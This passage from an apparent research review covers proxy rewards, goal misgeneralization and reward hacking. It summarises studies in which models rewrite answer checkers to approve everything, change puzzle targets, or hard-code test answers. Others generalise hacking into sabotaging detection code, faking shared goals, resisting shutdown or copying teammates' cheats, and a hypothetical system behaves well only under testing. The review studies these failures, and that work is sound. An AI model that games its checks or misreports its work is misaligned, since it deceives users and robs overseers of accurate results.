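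In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of them would still be rising. It makes sense where a fall would do serious harm and a missed gain would not.

It also needs an upper bound on θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if that bound is too low. With a written proxy reward, a team might estimate θ by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. Estimating θ is harder for a learned proxy because nobody has written the proxy down, so the team first has to infer from behaviour what the system is pursuing.

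### Which errors training will find

Counting the answers a system searches through isn't enough to estimate how hard the proxy will be pushed if training makes some answers more likely much faster than others. Shang and colleagues use the approach from their analysis of mediocre answers to sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. The same error can change category when the starting policy changes.

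The worst errors occur when the proxy rewards a bad answer more than the best one, because maximizing the proxy can then lead to the bad answer. But a bad answer can do harm even if the proxy ranks it below the best one. If its proxy reward is mediocre but above the model's current average, and the model is initially more likely to give it than the best answer, it can delay training just as a truly mediocre answer can. Checking only whether the proxy ranks the best answer first would miss this problem.

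Two kinds of error in a proxy reward are benign. The first is an error on an answer whose proxy reward is below the model's average reward at the start of training. Such an answer generally doesn't become more likely, so it matters little whether its reward should have been slightly higher or much lower. The exception is the best answer, which needs a high reward. The second is an error on an answer that the model almost never gives. This error is benign at first because each answer affects training in proportion to its probability.

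An error is beneficial if it gives a low reward to a mediocre answer that would otherwise have held training up, as in the earlier example. In simulations, such errors did speed up training, and they saved more time when the best answer was less likely at the start. The benefit also depends on how the model represents the answers, because a mediocre answer need not hold training up if learning it also makes the best answer more likely.

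The guarantee for improbable answers needs particular care, because it weakens exponentially as training goes on. Suppose the proxy is wrong only on a certain set of answers, by at most Δ. Shang and colleagues prove that, up to time T, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce nearly the same model, with probabilities differing by at most ε in total variation (half the sum of the differences), if the starting probability of that set is no more than

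2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T)),

where B is the size of the largest vector the model uses to represent an answer. Take B = 1, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.01. For T = 1, the guarantee covers errors on answers with a combined probability of up to about one in a million. For T = 2, it covers only those below about one in 24 billion.

The bound is probably very cautious, because models of this kind learn slowly about answers they rarely give, so exceeding it doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. But once a run exceeds it, the argument that "the model would almost never do that" depends on how long the training lasts. The fabrications that appear once in 10,000 answers may have no visible effect on a short run, but a longer run with the same reward model could still make them common.

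Shang and colleagues tested their account by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model to judge true quality. People usually assess reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer scores highest. The researchers adjusted this so that a wrong ranking doesn't count against a reward model if all the worse answers still score below the language model's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted better which reward model would lead to the most improvement.

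Ranking accuracy was still a poor predictor of the actual improvement. The correlation between them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons that involved improbable answers didn't consistently help, which suggests that errors on such answers were not the main reason for the poor prediction, at least in these runs.

In the partial credit experiments mentioned earlier, researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended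 to work. There were exceptions, including cases where half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the model's starting probability of following each instruction helps predict which reward will work but doesn't determine it.

### Put a number on the pressure

An estimate of the pressure on a proxy should include every stage that uses the proxy to choose between options. A team might train 20 versions of a model, release the one with the highest proxy score, and let that model pick the highest-scoring of 50 answers for each user. Both choices add to the pressure from training. Outsiders who gain from a high score can add more pressure that the team's own records won't show, as when people breed cobras to collect a bounty on them.

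Some of the pressure on a learned proxy may come from the system itself after training. A robot with a fixed habit of wiping desks does not search for better ways to wipe them. An agent that compares 10,000 plans by how much wiping they lead to puts much more pressure on its proxy. Giving it enough computing time to compare 10 million plans increases the pressure further, without any retraining.

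The team can then compare the planned pressure with the pressure it has tested. One fairly cheap test is to collect several thousand answers, pick the best by proxy score from groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, and pay experts to judge the winners. If the winners from larger groups are worse than those from smaller ones, the extra selection pressure is lowering quality. If they are worse than answers picked at random, selecting by the proxy at that pressure is worse than not using it.

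If the winners keep improving, the proxy is safe to push about as far as it was pushed in the test, but the result is little evidence about pushing it further. It takes a sample of about 3 million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million flaw at least once. A team whose system searches that many answers in use, but who has looked at only a few thousand, needs a way to find the dangerous situations without waiting for them to turn up.

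## Test the system where proxy and target separate

A test can reveal a learned proxy only if it includes situations where the proxy and the target require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines such situations precisely. In the paper, a *level* is one version of an environment, such as one of the many mazes a program can generate. For a policy π in a level θ, V(π, θ) is the expected total reward under the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less, and U(π, θ) is the same total under a proxy goal.

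- The level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes U also maximizes V. In symbols, argmax U(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ).
- The level is *C-distinguishing*, for a number C of zero or more, if some policy π that maximizes U has V(π, θ) < max V − C. A system could then pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall short of the best possible result by more than C.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the proxy is reaching the top-left corner of the maze. If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest route to the corner also leads to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is somewhere else within reach, the level is distinguishing, because the mouse could go to the corner and stay there. If walls block every route to the cheese, all policies earn zero, so the level is non-distinguishing.

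The definition of a C-distinguishing level refers to "some policy" because a proxy may not determine all of the agent's behaviour. Once the mouse has reached the corner, it can earn no more proxy reward, so it may stay there or go and get the cheese. Suppose the cheese is 10 steps from the start, or 40 steps by way of the corner, and each step of delay takes 0.1% off a reward, as in these experiments. The direct route then earns 0.991, the detour 0.962, and staying in the corner 0. Pursuing the same proxy can therefore reduce the reward by about 3% or eliminate it, depending on what the mouse does after reaching the corner.

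C measures the shortfall from the best possible result, so it corresponds to Neth's ideal loss and doesn't show whether the system did damage. The main experiments on goal misgeneralization share no baseline for measuring damage. Marklund and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues never define low reward formally, that Shah and colleagues give a random policy's score in only two of their examples, and that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the shortfall from optimal. But the rules of each environment usually show what would have happened without the agent, and comparing the results with that outcome ranks the cases quite differently from C.

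### Proxies that ignored the target

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, using modified arcade games. In one game, CoinRun, they trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the far end of the level.

An agent that runs through a whole level will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin influenced its behavior somewhat. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

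These agents lost most of the reward that the best possible play would have earned, so C is large. They lost nothing compared with having no agent, since an agent that stands still also earns 0 and one that runs to the end sometimes picks up 10 by luck. The proxy does not depend on the target, and it is harmless here because nothing on the way to the end carries a penalty and nobody else was going to collect the coin. If the agent had replaced a competent human player, the same behaviour would have lost the coins that the player would have found.

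When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and those agents could find coins anywhere in the level.

A maze experiment had a similar result. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better on fully random mazes, but until the region was quite large, they kept using location as a proxy even though it was already imperfect during training.

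In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. That figure comes from 102 trials and excludes those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Choosing the gem is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow objects. The training reward did not distinguish between these goals, so the harm from this proxy is undefined until someone specifies which one was intended.

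### Proxies that wasted effort

In Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. They then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

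The agent still opened chests, so it did better than no agent at all. It mainly lost time. At the 0.1% discount per step that these experiments also used, a chest opened 100 steps late is worth about 90% of its on-time value, so C is much smaller than in CoinRun. Occasionally, though, the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, at the edge of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed. In those episodes the same proxy caused a much larger loss, because the agent never gave up on the keys.

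The needless shields and the question "What's 6?", described earlier, resemble the needless keys. In each case the system still served the target, but pursuing the proxy used up something the target also needed, such as steps in the game or the user's patience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of Keys and Chests that limits episodes to 128 steps, so a mouse that makes long detours for keys can run out of time before opening all the chests.

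In the "cheese on a dish" environment, the cheese is usually on the dish during training, so reaching the dish is a proxy for reaching the cheese. The episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either object. When the two are apart, a mouse that goes to the dish therefore loses the cheese, though it is no worse off than a mouse that stays put. Without this rule, the detour to the dish might have wasted only a few steps.

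### Proxies that made things worse

The agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres fell below the baseline for two reasons. Visiting a wrong sphere carried a penalty, whereas CoinRun has no penalty for running past a coin. The new partner also always chose a wrong sphere, which reversed the correlation between proxy and target, whereas a partner that wandered off would only have removed it.

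This example is also better evidence than most because Shah and colleagues found it in an agent that other researchers had built for another purpose. The agent was never directly rewarded for following its partner, but its training included a side task of predicting the partner's location. The partner could also disappear for part of each episode, so that the agent had to remember the route.

The tree experiment is less clear-cut. An agent earned a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped in a small world that could hold 10 trees. With n trees standing, a new one appeared at each step with probability 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11, but never less than one in a million. On average, a new tree would take three or four steps to appear with nine standing, about 12 with one, and about a million with none, so the last tree was worth far more standing than chopped.

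The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase, in 256 copies of this world. It was clumsy at first, and getting better at chopping always raised its reward. Chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible therefore required the same improvements until the agent was skilled enough to clear the forest. It then cleared the forest in most of the copies and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when few remained. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, and the trees never came back.

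In those runs, the trained agent ended up worse off than an untrained one, which could have kept earning a little reward indefinitely by moving at random and occasionally chopping a tree. Whether the result was also worse than having no agent depends on the target. It was worse if the designers value standing trees, because the agent destroyed them, but not if only chopped wood counts, because a world without an agent produces none either. This proxy is dangerous because the damage remains after the behaviour stops, so stopping the agent once the reward falls is too late.

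InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, may be an example from language models. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave suggestions that included switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3, which did not have that training, responded to the same prompt with a list of unrelated questions. The training therefore made the model more harmful on this prompt.

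Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT learned to give informative answers because nearly all its training questions were ones it could answer informatively without causing harm. But the raters were told to prioritize helpfulness, so they may have preferred informative answers even when they were harmful. In that case, the model learned what the ratings rewarded, and its behavior is not goal misgeneralization, though the harm is the same.

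### Why training leaves the proxy in place

Sometimes the training data can't rule the proxy out. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. Both times, she took a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop, some of which were cheaper or left by day. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. But an assistant that favors high prices and night flights, and avoids stops even more strongly, would have made the same two choices, and on a new list of flights it picks the one Alice would like least.

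More often, training contains some evidence against the proxy, but too little to matter. The agent that gathered needless shields was never rewarded for them, but its training episodes were so short that always preferring shields barely reduced its reward. Agents trained in 100-step episodes regularly encountered stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

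Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result about this. Let total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that a share α of training levels are C-distinguishing, that a larger share β are C-distinguishing in use, and that all other levels are non-distinguishing. Training aims for the highest average reward but stops at some policy within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, that policy may be one that pursues the proxy perfectly in use and falls short of the best possible result there by more than βC. The proof constructs such a policy:

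1. In every level, let the policy do whatever is best for the proxy. Where several policies are equally good for it, and the level is C-distinguishing, choose one that costs the target more than C.
2. In non-distinguishing levels, this is also best for the target, so nothing is lost.
3. In the distinguishing levels of the training set, the policy can lose at most 1 each time. These levels make up a share α, so the average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε.
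4. In use, the policy loses more than C in a share β of levels.

For example, let α and ε both be 0.01, β be 0.9 and C be 0.5. The policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.45 in use. A team that looked only at average training reward would see almost nothing wrong. The theorem shows that training can end at such a policy, but whether it does depends on the learning method.

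The researchers trained agents in three small worlds based on those of Langosco and colleagues: cheese in the corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They used the standard method, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, and varied the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal from one in 100,000 to one in 10. In the dish world, about 1% was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal. In the other two worlds, it took about 10%. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish, so they had the skill but had learned the wrong goal.

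A run with cheese in the corner lasted 200 million steps, in batches of 256 mazes for 128 steps each, or roughly 1.6 million mazes. With the cheese placed at random in 1% of them, the agent saw about 16,000 such mazes and still failed to learn the intended goal reliably. So a team can't assume that a proxy is gone because the system has seen thousands of counterexamples. The share of counterexamples needed also varies widely, from 2% or less in CoinRun to about 10% in the maze, so a figure from one environment is a poor guide to another.

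### Training on the levels where the system falls furthest short

When rare levels have too little influence on an average, training can search for them deliberately. A policy's *regret* in a level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy for that level. Under *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the policy the highest average regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes that regret. If a mouse always went to the corner, the adversary would soon choose mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

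Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average reward in use, however the mix of levels changes. The argument is short:

1. The policy's regret in use can't exceed its regret under the adversary's choice of levels, which is the worst possible mix.
2. A policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
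3. The policy is within ε of that minimum, so its regret is at most ε under any mix.

The guarantee limits how much a learned proxy can harm the target, but a habit that loses less than ε in every level can survive. This suits a team that cares about damage to the target, since training acts mainly on the proxies that lose the most.

The guarantee also requires the adversary to measure regret rather than low reward. Some levels offer little reward to any policy, and an adversary that looked for low reward could keep choosing those instead of the levels that would expose the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that goal misgeneralization can survive that kind of training.

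Partial information can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a level has cheese behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse may open only one, with no clue which is right. Any policy has an expected regret of at least one half in the worse of the two arrangements. A policy that loses up to one half by chasing dishes in other levels would still be minimax, because improving it there would not lower the worst case.

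Real adversaries are imperfect as well. The researchers tested two existing methods that store 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly train the agent on them. One, called PLR, can only reuse levels found by random sampling. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small edits to stored ones. Each method used one of two estimates of regret. The practical estimate compares the agent's current score in a level with its highest score there so far. The idealized estimate uses a program that calculates the best possible score exactly. In Keys and Chests, this requires checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things.

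In the cheese-in-the-corner world, every combination learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the proxy, and some learned it with a much smaller share. The standard method failed at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The methods still failed in several ways:

- When distinguishing levels were very rare, the weaker methods seldom found any to store. When there were none, even ACCEL could not help, because the edits in the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could do so, it was able to prevent goal misgeneralization even from a starting share of zero.
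- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than the standard method. With only three chests among ten keys, the mouse rarely got a high score by luck. The best score on record was therefore too low, the regret looked small, and the adversary neglected the very levels that mattered.
- Some agents had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, agents that did well in most of them still failed in a few.

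An agent's own past scores won't reveal the waste caused by a proxy like the one in Keys and Chests. If the agent has never opened the chests quickly, its scores don't show how quickly it could have opened them. Testers need a better standard of comparison, such as an exact solver or a skilled human player.

The theorem and the experiments also assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels and that training can reach those levels. If the reward is wrong there, searching for high-regret levels will train the system more on the incorrect reward.

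### Finding out which proxy the system learned

Failing a test shows that a system isn't reliably pursuing the target, but usually more than one proxy could explain the failure. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To distinguish between these proxies, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to the spot just in front of the wall. Two parts of the agent had learned different proxies, so inferring its goal from either part alone could lead to wrong predictions about the whole system.

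The difference would matter if something fragile were beyond the wall, because a system that moves right would reach it and one that stops at the wall would not. Tests should therefore separate the likely proxies from one another, as well as from the target, wherever they differ in the harm they would cause.

Larger experiments have begun to map which proxies agents learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

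The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, since nothing in training required this. The researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score per agent. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour, but the opposite happened with the yellow gem, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

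Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even if the second object shared no feature with the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new object's other feature less than it otherwise would have. Testing a system only against its latest training goal could therefore miss a proxy from an earlier stage.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. They could fit it to agents trained in one stage and use it to predict the preferences of agents trained in two. The order of the stages mattered in some cases, but a version of the model that ignored order predicted almost as well. All the experiments used one kind of network and one learning algorithm, with a single run for each training history.

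These results help predict what an agent will pursue, but not what will be lost as a result, because the tests recorded only which object the agent reached.

The older experiments include penalties, but their designers chose them. If a wrong sphere had scored 0 instead of incurring a penalty, following the wrong partner would have counted as neutral. Experiments in small worlds can show that a certain combination of proxy and environment does harm, but not how often such combinations occur elsewhere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stayed constant in training cause a failure when varied.

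Outside a game, there are too many such features to list. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, and when she asks for a video call instead, it persuades her that eating out is safe. Before 2020, few testers would have thought to include a pandemic. A team can still vary the features it does think of, one at a time, and measure how well the system achieves the target compared with the best known policy and with whatever people would use instead of the system.

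Behavioural tests also have a limit that these small agents could not illustrate. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues the wrong goal but understands that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly. It would do what they want in every test it recognized as one. Its behaviour would reveal the difference between proxy and target only in situations where it believed that behaviour would have no consequences for itself.

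## Check whether a language model's reward hacking stays narrow

A maze agent that has learned the wrong goal can do harm only in mazes. A language model uses one network to write recipes, computer programs and medical advice, so a habit it learned from one flawed reward can appear in work that the reward never covered. Judging the habit therefore requires measuring both how much it harms the user's task and how far it has spread to other tasks. Both measurements are needed because some habits that do little harm to the task spread widely, and some that do serious harm don't spread at all.

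### Habits of style

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, studied a model with a known learned proxy, which they had instilled themselves. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python programs that write names in camelCase, contrary to Python's conventions. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the biases. The model also exploited the others, which it had encountered only in the documents.

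The naming habit is usually harmless, because a program runs the same whatever its variables are called. It spoils the answer only if other code expects a function under its conventional name. The harm from adding chocolate depends more on the request. Chocolate is fine in a cake, but it ruins a fish soup, and in a dog treat it could poison the animal. It therefore makes little sense to classify the chocolate habit as harmless or harmful in general. The proxy, a high score from the reward model, does not distinguish cakes from dog treats.

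Someone who saw only a few of these answers would probably attribute the oddities to taste. Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams of researchers who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams worked out the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not.

A similar habit has appeared in ChatGPT, whose mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* attributes the habit to a reward signal used to train a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The signal happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses contained on average about 78 times as many as other responses did.

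Mentioning a goblin in an answer about tax doesn't make the tax advice wrong. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes OpenAI as saying that a single goblin "could be harmless, even charming". But the habit also appeared outside the personality whose training had rewarded it. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded tic, especially if developers train on the model's own answers.

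In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so these changes did not correct what it had already learned from the reward. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to the prompt of its coding tool.

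### When the hack replaces the work

Habits of style leave most answers usable, but a hack can also replace the answer. The harm is then often hard to measure, because someone has to judge the true quality of the work. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a number puzzle. The model receives a few numbers and has to use each exactly once in an arithmetic expression that equals a target. One file contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and another contains a short program that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can edit the checker as well as fill in the blank.

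This gives two separate scores:

- The proxy reward is 1 if the checker, as the model returned it, reports success.
- The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers.

An answer counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The researchers trained the model on the proxy reward and a simple reward for correct formatting, and used the true reward only for measurement.

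In one puzzle the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. One trained model failed to find a solution, rewrote the checker to approve everything, and left the expression empty. Another worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

Most models didn't discover such tricks unaided. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to hack and the others got better at arithmetic. The researchers then tried training the models that hadn't learned to hack on worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept only the examples that passed the test, which is common practice. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and its successful cheats passed too. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples, about 1.2%, were hacks.

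After this first stage, the models still almost never hacked, but most began to within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, stayed close to zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. This fits Shang and colleagues' finding that a reward error does little at first if the model almost never gives the affected answer. The small number of demonstrations was enough to remove that protection, even though it was too small to change the models' visible behaviour.

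Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Larger shares made the behaviour appear earlier. In one small model, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all led to final hacking rates of about 80%. In two others, a 5% share led to final rates of roughly 19% and 40%, while the larger shares led to rates between 45% and 52%.

In the worst cases, hacking almost entirely replaced solving the task. Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96.3% of the puzzles, so it can have solved at most 3.7%. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning, it solved about 78%. In the original run, its true reward fell as hacking took over, so the model stopped using a skill it already had. In two other models, the true reward only levelled off when hacking began. Those models missed further improvement at the task, but a team that looked only at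 the true reward might have concluded that training had reached its limit.

The models then also cheated on ordinary programming problems that were not used in training. Khalifa and colleagues counted how many of the programs that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard problem set, did so by cheating. The share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for its code-specialized version. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after the worked examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final share was between 10% and 14% for the three models.

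On these problems, the models cheated by copying the expected answers from the tests instead of disabling the checker. One program was supposed to add up the squares of a list of numbers, but it returned a stored answer for each list in the visible tests and 0 for any other list. Another language model counted the instances of cheating, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are less certain than the rise.

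### From gaming tests to other misconduct

Reward hacking would be more worrying if it spread beyond cheating on tests like HumanEval to behaviour that has nothing to do with scores.

Anthropic looked for an early form of this in 2024. Its researchers trained a model in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The cheating did spread to this code, though rarely at that time. The model altered the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the training never did so in 100,000.

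Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) found a much broader effect from milder training examples in *School of Reward Hacks*. They fine-tuned several models, training them a little further on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work would be scored. The tasks were all short and unimportant, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Afterwards, the models gamed scores in new settings and tended to choose graders who knew less. Although none of the examples involved violence or power, the largest model, GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to avoid being shut down.

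The examples had harmed nobody, so anyone who checked only the training tasks would have judged this habit harmless. But Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of the demonstrations in that dataset were deliberate hacks, whereas hacks are normally rare among many honest examples. *School of Reward Hacks* is therefore good evidence that gaming scores can lead to worse behavior, but weaker evidence about how often it does so in ordinary training.

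*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, either through documents or in its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its real models. One hack was to make a program quit early with a code that signals success. At about the time the model learned to hack, its scores on several measures of misbehaviour also rose. It cooperated with users who had stated malicious aims, and it pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the software 12% of the time.

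Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it worked as an agent. A team that tests for wider misbehaviour only in chat could therefore miss it.

The study's most important result came from adding a line to the training prompts that described hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, at a rate of more than 99%, so the coding tasks fared no better than before, but its broader misbehaviour fell by between 75% and 90%.

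Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), by other researchers, repeated the experiment in a simpler, public environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking again raised misalignment, and inoculation prompting reduced it.

How the technique works is less clear. Khalifa and colleagues used a line that told the model about the loophole and how to exploit it. Two models then hacked nearly 100% of the time in training, but hardly at all once the researchers removed the line. The models may have learned to hack only when a prompt mentions the loophole. If so, the behaviour could return whenever a prompt contains a similar cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns of this kind of problem, in which common interventions leave broad misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers.

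### Copying a teammate

A habit can also pass from one model to another without training if one agent sees another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program fails. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. A cheating agent wrote code that passed the faulty test anyway. The user then gets a program that is deliberately wrong for at least one input and loses the chance to learn that the test needs fixing.

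Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. The cheating rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. The effect varied between models. In one comparison, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat.

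Vaid considers two reasons for the copying. The mark may act as permission, or the cheat may simply show the agent a method that works. Several results point to permission:

- A sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw an empty record without it. The sentence contained no method to copy.
- When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. An added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68%.

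But 68% is still a high copying rate for a cheat that an audit had condemned. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Permission can't explain that, so seeing the example must also have an effect.

Cheating carried over to new tasks only in some conditions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Cheating spread from a single planted cheater, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the networks' second problem, however,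 all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The cheating apparently depended on the text the agents were reading and stopped when that text was gone.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of these experiments, but cheating can also spread from a cheat that no one planted. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements. One found a way to fool the checker, and the system automatically added its false proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good techniques. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which discusses recent security incidents involving many agents, cautions that the agents that joined in may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would make the spread look stronger than it was.

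### What current cheating rates leave out

Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for safety, began publishing cheating rates for current models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

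| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

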